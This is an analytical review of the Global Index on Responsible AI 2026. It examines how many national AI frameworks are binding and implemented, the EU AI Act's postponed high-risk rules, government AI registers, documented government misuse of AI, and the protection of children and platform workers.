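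Stanford HAI reaches a conclusion similar to the Center's, that responsible AI is not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. Its evidence, mainly about companies, is mixed. Nearly all leading developers publish results on capability tests, but they seldom do so for safety or fairness tests, and their average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40 in 2025. Over the same year, however, the share of surveyed businesses with no responsible AI policies fell from 24% to 11%. The agreement between the two reports is some evidence that governance lags, but weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, because Adams and colleagues took their figures on investment and use from Stanford.

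WITSA's *The Global AI Index 2026* (2026), from an association of technology industry groups, finds that governance is ahead of AI infrastructure in many economies, because laws are cheaper and quicker to produce than data centres. This is plausible for the rules it describes, which concern cybersecurity and national control over technology. People in those countries may still lack enough protection, since a bank or ministry can buy an AI service that runs on computers abroad.

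### Are fewer rules a failure?

The word "lag" implies that governments should regulate AI more. Some disagree, and a government that does can regard having few AI rules as a success. In January 2025 the US government withdrew earlier directives on AI and promised to remove regulatory barriers. That December it moved against state AI laws, calling for a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The United States and the United Kingdom also declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that 60 countries endorsed in Paris in February 2025.

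The best argument for this view is that much of the necessary law already exists. If an employer may not reject applicants because of their race, the ban applies whether a manager or a program makes the decision. The Index credits frameworks that deal with AI, so a country with strong general laws and good courts can appear to protect people less than it does. General laws also stay useful longer, while a rule written for the chatbots of 2023 may not cover the software agents of 2026.

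Delay also deprives people of useful products. In work described by Stanford HAI, economists asked Americans how much money they would want in return for giving up all generative AI for a month. In early 2026, users wanted $125 on average, or $172 billion a year for 115 million users. A rule that keeps useful products off the market for a year would deprive people of some of that value, and the loss would never appear in a database of incidents.

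On the first point, general law helps only people who can use it. An applicant whom a program rejects may not know that a program was involved, and could hardly prove discrimination without seeing how it treated others. Rules that require disclosure, testing and human review fill that gap, which is why they have to mention AI. As for the benefits, the economists estimated only what generative AI is worth to its users. Their estimate leaves out harm to people whom the police arrest after a false facial match, or whose faces someone puts into pornographic videos. Even among users the value is very uneven, with a median of only $11.40 a month.

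It is also unclear whether light regulation attracts investment. Private AI investment grew by 160% in the United States in 2025 and by 7% in Europe, where the EU's AI Act was taking effect. But the United States was far ahead long before the Act. Japan, which has a law designed to promote AI, received $1.1 billion, less than France ($4.4 billion) or Germany ($3.9 billion), which are both subject to the Act.

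The two sides differ less in practice than in rhetoric. The US government promised to remove barriers, but in May 2025 it also enacted the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI fakes, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. The two sides mostly disagree about whether to act before there is clear evidence of harm. Waiting makes sense where a harm is easy to see and reverse, but less sense for a welfare algorithm whose errors may stay hidden for years.

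This dispute explains little of the low average. Japan scores about 56 and the United States about 53, both well above the average of 35. The average is low because of countries with few rules, and many of them have not chosen light regulation. Robert Opp, the chief digital officer of the UN Development Programme, writes in a foreword to the 2026 report that low implementation scores in developing countries reflect shortages of money, infrastructure, technical skill and bargaining power. The Index gives zero both to a government that decided against a rule on AI and to one that had nobody to write it, so it cannot separate these shortages from deliberate restraint.

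## How many of the rules are binding and put into practice?

Researchers looked at 17 policy subjects in 135 countries, which makes 2,295 possible cases of one country covering one subject. They found a framework in 963 of them. The framework is binding in about 40% of those 963 cases, and there is evidence of implementation in 55%.

Of the 2,295 possible cases, 17% have a binding framework, and about 23% have a framework with some sign of government action. These figures measure different things, since a government can carry out a non-binding strategy or pass an enforceable law and then not act on it. Adams and colleagues do not give an implementation rate for binding frameworks alone, so their report does not show how many rules are both enforceable and in use.

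### Where the binding rules are

In the Global South, 78% of the cases with a framework are non-binding, compared with 42% in the Global North. The regional figures vary more than these two averages suggest. The counts below follow from percentages that Adams and colleagues publish:

| Region | Possible cases | Cases with a framework | Binding cases | Binding share of cases with a framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
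| Northern America | 34 | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| Europe | 544 | 388 | 249 | 64% |
| South and Central America | 238 | 104 | 35 | 34% |
| Africa | 663 | 136 | 31 | 23% |
| Asia and Oceania | 510 | 207 | 42 | 20% |
| Caribbean | 136 | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| Middle East | 170 | 83 | 5 | 6% |
| World | 2,295 | 963 | 384 | 40% |

Governments in the Middle East have frameworks on about half of the subjects, more than the world average, but almost none of these frameworks are enforceable. For Africa, the Global Center on AI Governance gives slightly different numbers in its press release (21% of 170 cases), apparently because they include drafts.

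Binding rules look even rarer if we count documents instead of cases. Governments approved 197 frameworks during the study period, and 150 of them (76%) are non-binding. The executive summary gives 164 of 215, also 76%. The non-binding share is lower by case partly because a single law can produce many cases, especially if it applies in many countries.

A strategy can still steer a ministry's budget, but someone whom a hospital or employer treats unfairly normally can't take it to court.

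### How one EU law counts in 20 countries

EU regulations apply directly in every member state, so researchers could credit each one with the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on ten subjects:

- gender equality
- children's rights
- fairness
- transparency
- human oversight
- labour protections
- safety and security
- redress
- impact assessments
- misinformation and violence that AI makes easier

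On the other seven subjects, such as AI literacy and public procurement, researchers looked for national frameworks.

Adams and colleagues write that the Index covers 21 EU countries, but their table of scores lists only 20. If researchers counted EU law as binding in all 20 on all ten subjects, it would account for 200 of the world's 384 binding cases. Without those cases, 26% of Europe's remaining cases (49 of 188) would be binding, close to Africa's 23%.

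European governments might have written more binding rules on their own if the EU had not acted, because a member state has little reason to pass a national law on something the EU already regulates. Counting 200 cases rather than three laws is reasonable for measuring how many people have protection, since a worker in Latvia has the same rights under the AI Act as a worker in Germany. It is a poor way to measure how many governments have decided to bind themselves.

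The same problem affects the figures for change over time. Adams and colleagues count 76 gains in enforceability since the first edition, 67 in the North and nine in the South. They attribute 51 of the North's gains to the AI Act, which EU countries share. Without those 51, the North's lead is much smaller, at 16 gains to nine.

The figure of nine is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report. The report lists Peru, Mexico, Uruguay and Ethiopia among the countries that have added a framework on labour protections since the first edition, and it describes a binding law on the subject in each. That would be four gains on one subject alone, and Peru's decree creates enforceable obligations on 13 subjects. Adams and colleagues may have counted only rules that went from non-binding to binding, leaving out binding rules on subjects where a country previously had none. If so, nine understates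 how much binding law the South has added. The 78% and 42% are safer to use, because they describe the current rules and don't depend on how anyone defines a gain.

### The AI Act's new timetable

The Index credits a law once it is adopted, even if its main duties don't apply yet. This matters for the AI Act, which takes effect in stages. The dates below come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026:

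| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, such as those on social scoring and harmful manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, rules on governance, and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans, and a transparency duty for some older systems that generate content |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring |
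| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

Only the first two stages had begun when the survey closed on 30 September 2025. The rules for high-risk uses were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by 16 months. It also postponed the rules for AI in regulated products by a year. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's briefing *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), this was the first set of formal amendments to the Act. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for high-risk uses.

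One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company whose high-risk system meets an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. The European Commission asked two standards bodies to write the standards in May 2023. According to European Parliament Research, the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard came out only in October 2026. Member states also had trouble setting up the national authorities responsible for applying the Act.

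The postponed part contains much of what earned member states their points. The high-risk rules require human oversight, checks for bias in training data and, for many public bodies, an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. Employers must also tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide, lists among the uses covered software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan.

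People in the EU still have some rights during the delay. Since 2018, the GDPR has let them contest important decisions that a computer makes entirely on its own. A job applicant in Germany, for example, can already contest a rejection that a program made without human involvement. If a recruiter made the final decision with the program's help, the applicant may have to wait until December 2027 for the AI Act's protections.

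Besides postponing some rules, the Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or child abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's briefing, the Omnibus also gives the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo also criticises the delay, but from the opposite position to the Center's. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus, whose changes were mostly cosmetic, only gave the EU more time. If lawmakers come to agree with Raposo, they may cut the high-risk rules before anyone has had to follow them.

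The 51 gains still stand under the Index's definitions, because the AI Act is still a binding law and parts of it apply. But some of these gains are for protections that do not apply yet. The third edition will not correct this unless the Center changes its method, because that edition's study period ends on 30 September 2027, two months before the rules for high-risk uses begin to apply. Member states could therefore receive credit for the same duties in two editions before companies have to meet them.

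### Binding law in Peru, Ethiopia and the Kyrgyz Republic

Peru's Supreme Decree 115-2025-PCM covers more subjects than the adopted rules of any other country in the Global South. It fills in the details of an earlier law whose stated purpose is to promote the use of AI.

The decree works somewhat like the AI Act. It bans manipulative systems and sets out general principles, including non-discrimination, human oversight and sustainability. High-risk uses that require a human rights assessment include AI in education and access to essential services, and systems that affect recruitment, working conditions or how tasks are assigned. Digital services that use AI must take account of the different needs of children, adolescents, women and girls.

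Like the AI Act, the decree shows how much one document can change the figures. If all 13 subjects count as binding cases, Peru accounts for more than a third of the 35 in South and Central America. Without Peru, the region's binding share would fall from 34% to about 24%.

Peru still scores only 48 out of 100 for AI Policy, slightly less than Nigeria, which relies more on a non-binding strategy. Under the Center's formula, a perfect law with no government-led initiatives earns about 73 points on a subject, so perfect laws on 13 of the 17 subjects would give a country roughly 55. Peru's score is therefore about right for a broad law with little action so far to carry it out, as the decree was only three weeks old when the survey closed. But enforcement may be a problem throughout the region, since researchers found no government-led initiative on redress in any of the 14 countries of South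 and Central America.

Ethiopia and the Kyrgyz Republic instead put rules on automated decisions into broader laws. Ethiopia's 2024 data protection law requires employers to tell staff about automated decisions and profiling. It also lets people ask for a human to step in when a decision is fully automated. The Kyrgyz Republic's 2025 Digital Code lets people object to automated decisions and appeal to a regulator or a court. It also requires risk assessments of AI systems, including their effects on the environment.

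These laws show that a country can create enforceable rights without being rich or passing a separate AI act. It is too early to say how well the rights work, and the Index does not measure that.

### What counts as implementation

The implementation rate of 55% is an average of 66% in the Global North and 45% in the Global South. Researchers recorded 691 implementation activities in total. Of the 135 countries, 104 have at least one active framework, and the activities they use to carry out their frameworks are mostly modest:

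| Type of activity | Countries | Share of the 104 |
|---|---|---|
| Training courses and workshops | 70 | 67% |
| Independent oversight bodies | 28 | 27% |
| Standards or certification | 23 | 22% |
| Monitoring and evaluation systems | 22 | 21% |
| Advisory processes with several groups of stakeholders | 16 | 15% |

Elsewhere in the report, Adams and colleagues count 29 countries with oversight bodies and 25 with monitoring, without explaining the difference. On either figure, around three quarters of governments with a framework have no independent body to check whether anyone follows it.

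Training can be the right way to carry out a framework on skills, but it is a weak way to carry out one on fairness, because a workshop for officials doesn't give people a way to complain about a biased decision. Some activities are even weaker. Brazil gets credit for acting on labour protections because its labour ministry set up a group to study AI's effect on employment and another public body held a hearing on AI and the job market. These steps may lead to protections for workers, but they don't provide any yet.

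In Africa, implementation rates vary widely by subject. Frameworks on labour and skills have the continent's highest rate, at 66% (19 of 29 cases). The rate for ethics and sustainability, which includes fairness, transparency and human oversight, is 20% (nine of 44). Governments that run courses have seldom taken visible action on oversight. A country's overall rate therefore depends partly on which subjects it chose to cover.

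It is hard to say whether 55% is too high or too low. One initiative is enough for a case to count, so the figure is too high as an estimate of how many frameworks governments seriously carry out. Three other considerations suggest that it is too low:

- More than half of the 376 frameworks that researchers assessed were new. Governments had less than two years to act on them.
- Governments that publish little look less active than they are.
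- The definition suits strategies better than laws. Adams and colleagues give a long list of examples, from budget lines and audits to awareness campaigns, but do not mention fines, prosecutions or court rulings. If a court orders a company to stop using a discriminatory program, that is implementation in the ordinary sense, though it may not count as a government-led initiative.

Publication may also explain some of the gap between North and South, since wealthier governments tend to put more documents online, which makes their programmes easier to find. EU law has the opposite effect. Researchers judged implementation only at national level, so work by the EU's AI Office doesn't count for member states. The AI Act adds several cases for each member state, and each case counts as unimplemented until the national government acts on it. The North's 66% might well be higher if researchers had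 counted EU-level action.

### Capacity, bargaining power or a first stage?

Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme (UNDP) blames weak implementation mainly on a lack of capacity, writing that "implementation gaps, in many contexts, are development gaps". Besides staff and money, a regulator needs to know where AI systems are in use. In UNDP's work in more than 50 countries, AI has arrived gradually through procurement and ordinary office software, and rarely through a single national decision. The rules often don't reach AI adopted this way.

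This explanation fits the South's lower implementation rate and Africa's pattern of courses without oversight. It explains the lack of legal force less well. Ethiopia and the Kyrgyz Republic are much poorer than the Gulf states but have passed binding laws on automated decisions. Six of the ten Middle Eastern countries in the Index are Gulf monarchies, most of them rich, yet the region has only five of the 83 binding cases. Its governments have initiatives on 28% of subjects, compared with 39% in Asia and Oceania, so money does not guarantee action either. Some of these governments may simply publish less about what they do.

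Vilas Dhar, whose foundation funds work on AI for the public good, thinks countries in the South lack bargaining power, not legal skill, and points to Peru and Uruguay as proof of that skill. These countries depend on foreign technology that they can't yet replace, so a government that imposes strict duties risks losing investment or access. Adams and colleagues similarly argue that many governments are trying to attract investment and secure infrastructure that large technology companies control.

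The mechanism is plausible, but Dhar's own examples partly count against it. Peru has no more power over foreign technology companies than many countries that have only a strategy, yet it issued a binding decree. Governments also need little leverage to bind their own ministries, so if bargaining power were the main obstacle, we would expect them to do that first. But researchers found no framework on disclosing government algorithms in any of the 39 African countries. Dhar could reply that foreign suppliers resist disclosure too, and that Peru's decree won't be properly tested until a regulator tries to enforce it against a large company.

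A more optimistic explanation is that soft law is a sensible first stage. A government that is still learning how people use AI can revise a guideline in weeks, whereas a bad law may last for years. Adams and colleagues accept that non-binding frameworks can build consensus and prepare the way for regulation. The EU's experience lends some support to caution, since it passed detailed duties before the standards for meeting them existed and then had to postpone the duties.

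Dhar warns that once nearly all governments can point to a commitment, they face less pressure to turn it into protection. The small number of gains in the South could be early evidence of this, especially if a gain means that a non-binding rule became binding. But two years is a short time for such a change. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, the EU adopted it in 2024, and its last rules will apply in 2028.

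These explanations can all be true at once. Dhar mainly explains why rules lack legal force, while Opp mainly explains why governments don't carry them out. Opp also includes bargaining power among the things developing countries lack. The data are enough to reject the simplest version of the capacity argument, that poor countries cannot write binding rules, but they do not show why a particular government chose a strategy over a law.

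Some of these explanations could be tested. A researcher could use the Center's published data to compare countries with similar incomes and see whether implementation is better where the World Bank rates public services more highly. Testing the role of bargaining power would require new data, because no indicator measures how far a country depends on foreign cloud providers or promised investment. The best way to test whether non-binding frameworks are a first stage towards binding law is to follow the same subjects into the third edition and count how many of the frameworks have become law. By the end of that edition's study period, a country that published its strategy in 2024 will have had about three years, roughly as long as the EU took to turn a proposal into the AI Act.

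## Do governments disclose and control their own use of AI?

Many governments have rules about openness in AI, but few have rules about telling the public which AI systems they use. Adams and colleagues found frameworks on transparency in 58% of countries, on buying AI for the public sector in 26%, and on disclosing the government's own algorithms in only 18%. In 35 countries, researchers found credible evidence that the government had used AI in ways that seriously threaten rights.

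Adeleke and colleagues point out that governments both regulate and use AI, and that they have privileged access to sensitive data. People who distrust a government's software can't switch to another tax authority or border police the way they could change banks, and they can hardly challenge a model they don't know exists. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk model that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. Many families had to repay money they didn't have, and the Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

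Governments have some good reasons for secrecy. If a benefits agency published exactly what triggers a fraud check, fraudsters could avoid those triggers. But that risk seldom justifies hiding that a system exists, what it is for or who built it.

### Does the 18% count only legal requirements?

Adams and colleagues write that 24 countries (18%) require disclosure of government AI use. Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme makes the same claim in one foreword. In the other, Vilas Dhar writes instead that fewer than one in five governments disclose their use of AI.

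Twenty-four countries have adopted a framework on disclosing government use of AI. Under the Center's scoring rules, a framework can be a non-binding strategy or guideline, so fewer than 24 countries probably have a legal duty to disclose. Adams and colleagues cite, for example, a Brazilian handbook on generative AI for public servants, which they describe as "mandating" disclosure. Having a framework also doesn't prove that a government discloses anything. Researchers found government-led initiatives on disclosure in 22 countries, but an initiative doesn't have to be a public register.

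The counts below follow from the percentages that Adams and colleagues publish for each region:

| Region | Countries | With a framework on transparency | On buying AI | On disclosing government algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 32 | 29 | 12 | 10 |
| Asia and Oceania | 30 | 17 | 9 | 6 |
| South and Central America | 14 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Middle East | 10 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Africa | 39 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
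| Caribbean | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Northern America | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| World | 135 | 78 | 35 | 24 |

The treatment of EU law exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because the Center credited member states with EU law on transparency but required national frameworks for disclosure and procurement. This is a little harsh, since the AI Act as adopted in 2024 also requires public authorities to register the high-risk systems they use in an EU database, though entries on policing and migration go into a section that the public cannot see. But the gap also exists outside Europe, where 48% of countries have a framework on transparency and 14% have one on disclosure.

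### Rules for buying AI

Governments buy much of their AI from companies, and a ministry has the most influence over a supplier before it signs the contract. If the contract doesn't give the ministry access to test results, it may later be unable to explain the system's decisions.

Australia's 2024 framework for AI in government covers procurement fairly well. It calls for clear accountability, proof that the supplier has tested the system's performance, and a check that staff understand how the system works. Under the framework, the supplier should also pass on enough knowledge for the government to switch to another supplier. Chile's Directive No. 44, from December 2023, guides officials from defining the problem to managing the contract, and covers bias and audits.

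Adams and colleagues call these "mandates", although the title of Chile's directive describes its contents as recommendations. As with disclosure, not all of the 35 countries with a framework on procurement require officials to follow it. Only 15 countries have both a framework and a government-led initiative on the subject. One of them is Brazil, where five government agencies built an online platform to help public bodies buy AI.

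### What Canada, the Netherlands and Colombia publish

Adams and colleagues single out three countries for disclosure. Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that make or help make decisions about people. Before using one, a federal department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that rates how much harm the system could do. The department must publish the result and tell people that it is using automation.

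Canada also released an AI register in November 2025, after the Index's survey had closed. It covers many tools that the directive doesn't, such as those for internal office work. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the register, counts 409 systems in 42 departments and agencies. Each entry describes what the system can do and lists its main users, stage of development, supplier and any official store of personal information it draws on.

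In the Netherlands, the legal basis is the Open Government Act, a general law on access to government information. The country also has a public Algorithm Register and a method for assessing how an algorithm affects fundamental rights before an agency uses it. Adams and colleagues describe the register as an inventory of "all government algorithms". Digital Watch, an online guide to digital policy, more cautiously says public bodies use it to publish information on "impactful algorithms", including high-risk AI.

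Colombia's Joint Directive 007 of 2025 is the broadest of the three. Public bodies must publish at least each system's purpose, the data it uses and who developed it. High-impact systems need fuller disclosure, and the directive also provides for impact analysis and for access to either the source code or a meaningful explanation. But Colombia's attorney general and ombudsman issued it on 30 September 2025, the last day of the study period, so Colombia received credit for it before any agency had time to comply.

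### How complete are the registers?

The best evidence comes from the Netherlands, where official watchdogs have checked the government's use of AI. In October 2024 the Court of Audit, which examines government spending and performance, published a survey of AI in central government and found that only 5% of the systems were listed in the public Algorithm Register. Agencies had no legal duty to register them at the time, and some systems were only experiments.

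Agencies also often failed to assess the risks of their systems. They classified most as "minimal risk", but the Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) warns that even these may violate privacy or unfairly disadvantage some people. According to NL Times (2024), most organisations had no more than three AI systems, while the police had 23 and the benefits agency UWV had ten. One of UWV's systems predicts who will have no income when a benefit ends, so the agency can offer support. The auditors could not rule out that some government systems would fall under the EU bans due in February 2025.

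In March 2026 the Dutch data protection authority said it was concerned about a "lack of progress" in registering government algorithms, according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026). The authority also found that organisations often label AI systems as mere algorithms, which matters because the AI Act's duties apply only to AI. Dutch policy doesn't encourage a narrow reading of the term. The law journal article *Netherlands* (2026) notes that the national action plan uses a European Commission definition that covers systems which analyse their environment and act on it.

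Outsiders can fill some of the gaps in what governments disclose. AI Justice Atlas' *The Netherlands*, from the University of Oxford, lists 14 named tools in Dutch criminal justice, from general chatbots such as ChatGPT to a "Threat to Life Model". It also reports that some training is available to users but is neither systematic nor compulsory.

Less is known about Canada. *Bureaucratic Silences* examines how the register describes federal systems but does not audit them or look for missing ones. The register's total of 409 includes early projects, so it is not the number of systems in use. Measuring the register's completeness would require comparing it with an independent list, such as one compiled from contracts and staff surveys. The Dutch auditors used their own survey to make this comparison.

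The Netherlands has the highest AI Policy score of the 135 countries. If its register was that incomplete in 2024, a framework and an initiative on disclosure are weak evidence that the public can see how a government uses AI.

### What researchers found in 35 countries

For the indicator on misuse, researchers looked for government AI in seven categories:

- biometric surveillance, such as facial recognition in public places
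- misuse in criminal justice and law enforcement
- social scoring, which rates people by their behaviour or characteristics
- cyberattacks that use AI
- disinformation or influence operations
- AI weapons, or the use of AI in armed conflict
- public services that discriminate

They could record one case per category. Adams and colleagues don't print the number for each country, but it follows from the size of the penalty, which anyone can work out from the published scores:

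| Categories with a documented case | Countries |
|---|---|
| 4 | China, Netherlands |
| 3 | Belarus, Israel |
| 2 | Brazil, France, Germany, Greece, India, Ukraine, United Kingdom, United States |
| 1 | Australia, Bangladesh, Bolivia, Canada, Chile, Ghana, Japan, Kenya, Kuwait, Kyrgyz Republic, Malaysia, Mexico, Montenegro, Myanmar, Nepal, Pakistan, Portugal, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Spain, Uganda, United Arab Emirates, Uruguay |

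That makes 53 cases. Adams and colleagues write that more than half involved mass biometric surveillance, but it is unclear whether they mean more than half of the cases or of the countries.

The report doesn't describe any of the cases, so readers need the Center's dataset to judge them. Three well-known examples from the study period show how much the categories differ. They involve countries on the list but may not be the cases the researchers recorded.

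In Britain, police use cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. The Guardian reported in May 2025 that police had scanned nearly 4.7 million faces in 2024, more than twice as many as the year before. London's Metropolitan Police credits the technology with more than 1,000 arrests. Critics object that the police check huge numbers of people they don't suspect of anything.

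France's family benefits agency gives recipients a risk score to decide whom to investigate for overpayments. In October 2024, 15 organisations, including Amnesty International and the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, challenged the system in France's highest administrative court. They argued that it discriminates, because having a low income or being unemployed raises a person's score.

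The third example is from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

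If researchers recorded all three, each would count as one case, however much harm it did.

A place on the list doesn't prove that a government broke the law, because the Index's categories are broader than the legal bans. The Center gave researchers the EU's AI Act as a reference for what counts as unacceptable, but the Act doesn't apply to military systems, and it lets police use live facial recognition in a few situations, such as a search for a missing person.

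### Do open countries look worse?

Canada and Germany are on the list, while Turkmenistan, Egypt and Azerbaijan are not. Russia and Iran are missing because the Index doesn't cover them. The researchers needed public evidence, which is easier to find where journalists can investigate and agencies have to answer questions. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that transparent countries may be subject to "detection bias" and that abuses elsewhere may go unreported.

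The published scores fit this concern. Of the 45 countries with the highest overall scores, 19 have a documented case of misuse, compared with 11 of the middle 45 and five of the lowest 45. The 35 countries with a case also average about 31 out of 100 for CSO Engagement, which covers civil society groups' work on AI, while the others average about 13.

Some of this pattern must reflect real differences in use. A government needs cameras, data and money to run mass facial recognition, and South Sudan has less of all three than Germany. Only three of the 39 African countries are on the list, probably for both reasons.

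Adams and colleagues reply that the variety of countries on the list shows that researchers can collect such evidence. China and Belarus support their point, since neither is very open and both are near the top of the table. But foreign journalists and researchers have studied surveillance in China for years, and few of them pay the same attention to Turkmenistan. The report also thanks its researchers by name, so a researcher who lives under a repressive government may be reluctant to document that government's abuses.

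A documented case is good evidence that a government used such a system, but the absence of one means little unless somebody was free to investigate. The lack of documented cases is therefore much stronger evidence of non-use in Norway than in Turkmenistan.

This bias can also weaken the reward for openness. Full marks on the disclosure indicator add 4 points to a country's overall score. If a country scores about 77 before penalties, as the Netherlands does, a first documented case lowers its score by 3.1 points, and a second brings the total loss to 5.4. A government whose register helps journalists uncover two abuses could therefore score lower than if it had published nothing.

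### Is a maximum penalty of 10% enough?

China has documented cases in four categories and receives the largest possible penalty, which lowers its score from 48.4 to 43.6. It still ranks 42nd of 135, and its score is well above the average of 35. The penalty would have to be about 28% to bring China's score down to the average.

The penalty is meant to keep good performance elsewhere from fully offsetting abuse. Yet China could offset its whole penalty by raising its AI Policy score by 9 points, without ending any of the penalized uses.

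Adams and colleagues admit this weakness and say they will keep refining the approach, but they defend it by arguing that the Index is meant to track governments' commitments and progress. This is a fair defence of a small penalty, but it fits less well with the name of the Index, because most people would expect a score for responsible AI to depend heavily on whether a government uses AI to persecute people.

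A larger penalty of the same kind would make other problems worse. Because the penalty is a percentage, doubling it would take 15.4 points from the Netherlands but only 9.7 from China. Countries that nobody has investigated would lose nothing, and this uneven evidence is the best argument for keeping the penalty small.

Grading cases by severity would help more than raising the limit. The Center could ask how many people a system affects, whether it can lead to detention or death, and whether a court can stop it. Reviewers would disagree about some cases, but they already make similar judgements about how well a policy covers its subject. The Center could also remove misuse from the score and report it next to each country's result, with a note on how freely people there can investigate the government. Readers would see that China and the Netherlands each have four documented cases, and could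 examine those cases before treating the two countries as equals.

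## Which people and harms do the rules leave out?

Governments have done more to teach people about AI than to protect particular groups from it. Adams and colleagues found activity on AI literacy in 106 of the 135 countries. They found a framework on children's rights in 55 countries, only 27 of which show evidence of implementing it.

Those two totals exaggerate the difference, because the 106 includes countries that have only an initiative, such as a training course, while the 55 all have a framework. The table compares like with like, using counts that follow from the published percentages:

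| Subject | Frameworks in Europe (32 countries) | Frameworks elsewhere (103 countries) | Frameworks, all countries | Initiatives, all countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reskilling | 25 | 47 | 72 | 77 |
| AI literacy | 25 | 46 | 71 | 86 |
| Safety and security | 27 | 42 | 69 | 48 |
| Children's rights | 25 | 30 | 55 | 37 |
| Gender equality | 24 | 31 | 55 | 41 |
| Misinformation and violence | 24 | 25 | 49 | 47 |
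| Cultural and linguistic diversity | 19 | 28 | 47 | 52 |
| Labour protections | 25 | 14 | 39 | 30 |
| Environmental impact | 13 | 23 | 36 | 29 |

The preference for training is clearest in governments' initiatives. Of the Index's 17 policy subjects, the three with the most initiatives are AI literacy, public-sector skills (78 countries) and reskilling. These three and language are the only subjects on which more countries have an initiative than a framework. A government can act on all four by offering something, such as a course or a dataset, without restricting anyone.

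The preference is weaker in the frameworks governments write. More countries have frameworks on transparency (78) than on any other subject. Frameworks on human oversight and fairness are about as common as those on the two skills subjects in the table. Governments more often adopt general principles that protect everybody than rules for a particular group or harm.

In Europe, as many countries have a framework on labour protections as on reskilling, largely because researchers credited EU member states with EU law on labour protections. In South and Central America, six countries have a framework on labour protections and six have one on reskilling. In the rest of the world, 41 countries have a framework on reskilling and eight have one on labour protections.

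### Children

Sixty-five countries have a framework or an initiative on children's rights, compared with 106 for AI literacy. Governments also act on their literacy frameworks more often. About 51 of the 71 countries with a literacy framework have a matching initiative (72%), compared with 27 of the 55 with a children's rights framework (49%).

AI literacy lessons may help a 14-year-old recognise a fake image, but they won't stop a classmate from making one of her. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse material from the internet, counted 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. Children also face risks they can't see, such as profiling by educational software.

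The lessons themselves may be poor. In a 2026 study of South Africa, Leah Junck, who co-wrote the Index, warns that policies define AI literacy too broadly to help teachers. Overworked teachers who are new to AI are then unlikely to adapt lessons to their pupils.

The Gambia's 2024 policy on protecting children and vulnerable groups online requires internet providers, mobile networks, developers of products and content, and the police to help reduce online risks, including those that AI makes worse. A cybersecurity directorate oversees the policy, but because it is not a law, a family may have no way to enforce it in court.

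In September 2025, two ministers in Kazakhstan approved a plan for AI in schools and colleges. It makes AI literacy a basic skill for pupils and teachers, requires attention to pupils' privacy, and forbids discrimination, particularly against those with special educational needs. But the plan concerns education, so it does little about the chatbots that children use at home. Nigeria also combines training with rules on children's data.

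Global Issues' *New coalition puts children’s rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026) reports that governments, UN agencies, technology companies and civil society groups launched a coalition on children's rights and AI in Geneva on 7 July 2026. The coalition starts from the UN's Convention on the Rights of the Child, which nearly every government has ratified. Those governments therefore already have duties to children. The harder task is to decide what each company and ministry must do about AI.

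### Workers

*Algorithmic management* means using software to do part of a manager's job, such as assigning tasks, tracking how fast people work, setting their pay, rating them, and disciplining or dismissing them. For example, a delivery app might offer a courier fewer orders after a few poor ratings, and the courier might never learn why. Employers in many industries now use such systems.

Labour protection is one of the slowest-growing subjects in the Index. Only 15 countries have added a framework on it since the first edition. Of the 39 countries that now have one, 18 show evidence of implementation. The frameworks cover discrimination in areas such as hiring and dismissal in 35 countries, and require some transparency about AI in management in 34.

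Only Mexico, Singapore, Uruguay and Chile address workers' rights to organise and bargain collectively when AI changes their work, and they do so specifically for platform workers, who get jobs through an app or website. These rights matter even where AI systems are transparent, because a courier who knows why her pay fell may still need to bargain alongside other couriers to get the formula changed.

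Uruguay's Law 20.396, from February 2025, is among the most detailed of these frameworks. Platform companies must give workers minimum pay, limits on working time, accident cover and access to social security. The companies must also disclose the automated systems that monitor workers or make decisions about them, and the main factors in those decisions. Anyone suspended or dismissed by a system has a right to a written explanation. Self-employed platform workers can also form unions and negotiate for better terms than the legal minimum.

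All these duties fall on platforms. A warehouse employee whose shifts are set by similar software would need a different law.

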